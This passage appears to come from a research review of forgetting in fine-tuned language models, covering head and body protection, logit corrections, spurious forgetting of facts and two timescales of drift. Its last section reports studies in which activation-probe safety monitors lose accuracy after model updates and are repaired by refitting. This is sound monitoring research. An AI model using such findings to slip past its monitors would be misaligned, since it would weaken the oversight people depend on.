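The protected head still worked, reaching 80.7% accuracy on the fully protected model's features. It reached only 0.6% on the features of its own body, because they had drifted. In the version that protected only the body, the head caused much of the accuracy loss, and replacing it raised accuracy from 23.8% to 61.8%. This was still about 19 points below 80.7%, although the 61.8% figure varied by 20 points between runs.

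In these results, the damage came from changes in both the representation and the head, and keeping the old head intact doesn't prevent it. The probes show that a newly fitted head can repair it.

Weight tying probably explains part of the pattern, because leaving the shared matrix unprotected changes the body's inputs as well as its outputs. In Qwen3-8B, which has separate input and output matrices, protecting the body and the input vectors gave 79.2% accuracy after five tasks, compared with 83.1% for full protection and 18.0% for protecting only the output layer. Most of the accuracy depended on the body in this model too, though the experiment was run only once.

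### How small a correction is enough

Kim and Choi also kept each version's own head and fitted small corrections to it with labelled examples of the old classes. One added a bias for each token used in the labels and a single scale for all the logits, much as BiC does for new classes. Another changed the feature vector $h$ just before the head:

$$h \rightarrow h + (h \cdot v) \, u$$

This adds a multiple of one fixed vector $u$, and the multiple depends on how far $h$ points along $v$. Using several pairs of $u$ and $v$ makes the correction more flexible.

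| Version | No correction | Bias and scale | One pair | Four pairs | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body protected | 24.7% | 56.5% | 84.4% | 86.5% | 87.8% |
| Head protected | 0.6% | 3.3% | 28.9% | 75.5% | 88.9% |

Recency bias seems to account for a good part of the loss when only the body was protected. Restricting that version to the label tokens of the correct group raised its accuracy on two groups of old classes from 29.4% to 72.6%. When only the head was protected, the same restriction gave 14.9%, and bias corrections barely helped.

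In a tied model, this kind of correction has the advantage of leaving the input vectors unchanged, but it doesn't carry over to classes it wasn't fitted on. When Kim and Choi fitted it on one group of old classes and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 29% to about 20% in the body-protected version and from 85% to about 35% in the fully protected model. The learner would therefore need labelled examples of every old class, as it would when refitting the head on stored examples.

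### Facts that come back without a new head

Further training on only the new data can sometimes bring old knowledge back. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, study this as a form of spurious forgetting, a term they credit to a 2025 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They pretrained a small transformer on invented biographies of 4,000 people. For each attribute, such as home town or employer, they split the possible answers in half, using one half for people in group A and the other for people in group B. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

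In a standard transformer, recall of group A's facts fell from near 100% to 53% within 30 steps, rose to 93% without replay, and then slowly declined to 75%. At the 53% low, the right answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half for 97% of the facts.

The new facts had pushed all the old feature vectors in roughly the same direction. If every vector $h$ moves by the same shift $s$, then

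$$w_k \cdot (h + s) = w_k \cdot h + w_k \cdot s$$

so answer $k$ gains the same bonus on every old question. Here the shift favoured the half that contained the new answers. Palit and colleagues computed the average change in the logits over the old facts about each attribute and subtracted it. This raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%.

The shift reversed because a transformer rescales each feature vector to a fixed length before the output layer. If a vector has a part of length 1 that identifies the person and a shared part of length 3, rescaling the vector to length 1 shrinks the identifying part to 0.32. Early in training, this shrinkage helps because the identifying parts of the new people still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new people, it needs longer identifying parts, so training shrinks the shared part for both old and new facts. Changes specific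 to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, on 422 facts from CounterFact, a set of simple factual statements. The model recalled 87% of them before training on new facts. They compared new facts about invented people, whose answers were random, with facts about real products and their makers. They also edited the trained weights by removing the strongest direction from the change in each matrix of the body, leaving the output layer untouched.

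| New facts | Steps | Old facts recalled | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% |

Recall partly recovered on its own before declining again when the facts were about invented people, but it never recovered when they were about real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product gives some information about the kind of maker, so the shared shift keeps helping with the new facts and training does not undo it.

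Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The edit did lower recall of the new product facts from 100% to 66% at step 400, but it still did better than stopping the training early. When each model recalled 34% of the new product facts, the edited one recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%. The experiment covers one pretrained model. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one, which makes a shift away from the old answers more likely.

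The output layer contributed little to this behaviour. In a simplified two-layer model that behaved the same way, freezing the output layer during training on new facts raised the recovered accuracy only from 56% to 61%.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

Old behaviour returned in those experiments because the shift began to interfere with the new facts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a case without this interference. They trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, in which each symbol could expand in six ways. They then continued training on sequences that used only three of the six expansions.

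The first measure was the share of deleted rules in the text the model generated, which fell from half to nearly zero early in training. The second compared the model's features for two inputs that differed only in whether they used a kept rule or a deleted rule with the same meaning. A score of 1 means the features match. The score stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps, and the model could still use deleted rules in the input to predict what came next.

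Suppression of the output and loss of the old features depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. The optimiser, Adam, moves each weight by about $\eta$ per step. If the steps all point the same way, a weight moves about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, so the time to cover a given distance is proportional to $1/\eta$. If the steps vary randomly, the weight moves about $\eta \sqrt{t}$, and the time is proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make a steady change 3 times as fast and a random drift 9 times as fast. Suppression of the output scaled like a steady change, and loss of the features scaled like a random drift. Luo and colleagues conclude that accumulated noise in the updates, not the new objective, slowly destroys the old features. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values, as *STABLE* does, delayed or prevented this damage.

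Fast suppression doesn't depend only on the output layer either. Luo and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around its pretrained weights, which prevents its features from adapting. The approximation suppressed the lowest-level rules as quickly as the real network did, but the higher-level rules more slowly.

The deleted rules did not return by themselves, even after ten million steps. Text containing deleted rules didn't prompt the model to write more of them. Retraining on the original data brought them back. Before the features drifted, the upper three levels returned much faster than a new network could learn them, but after the drift, only the top level did. Luo and colleagues retrained the whole network, so this doesn't show how much a new output layer alone would recover.

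A similar separation appeared in a transformer with 34 million weights that was pretrained on mixed English and French text and then trained only on English. The model stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, but its features differed between real and scrambled French sentences until later. If retraining began before that difference disappeared, French came back almost immediately. In two Qwen2.5-Coder models, the separation appeared only in some tests.

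The training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant can have a milder effect of the same kind. *Represented but misread* (2026) fitted probes for a text's authorship to six families of models before and after this training. After it, the probes changed little at the positions of the text, but at the position where the model forms its answer, they did worse on at least one set of texts in four of the six families.

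### Probes as monitors

A linear probe kept as a safety monitor, for example to flag harmful requests, is also a head on features that later training can move. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of monitor on two chat models, updated the models and applied the old probes unchanged. Storing the weights at lower precision hardly changed the probes' AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Fine-tuning with small add-on weights reduced AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the base model also had low-precision weights. Over all updates, drops of this size occurred in 57% of the tests for a monitor of personal information but only 8% for one that separates unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe. Refitting the probes recovered most of the loss, and realigning the new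 activations without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less decay in four other base models. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in their chat versions and in versions trained on a stronger model's reasoning, but the old probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Both studies used the same set of prompts for unsafe requests, so their results agree on that monitor, and the larger losses in Duan's study came mostly from other subjects.
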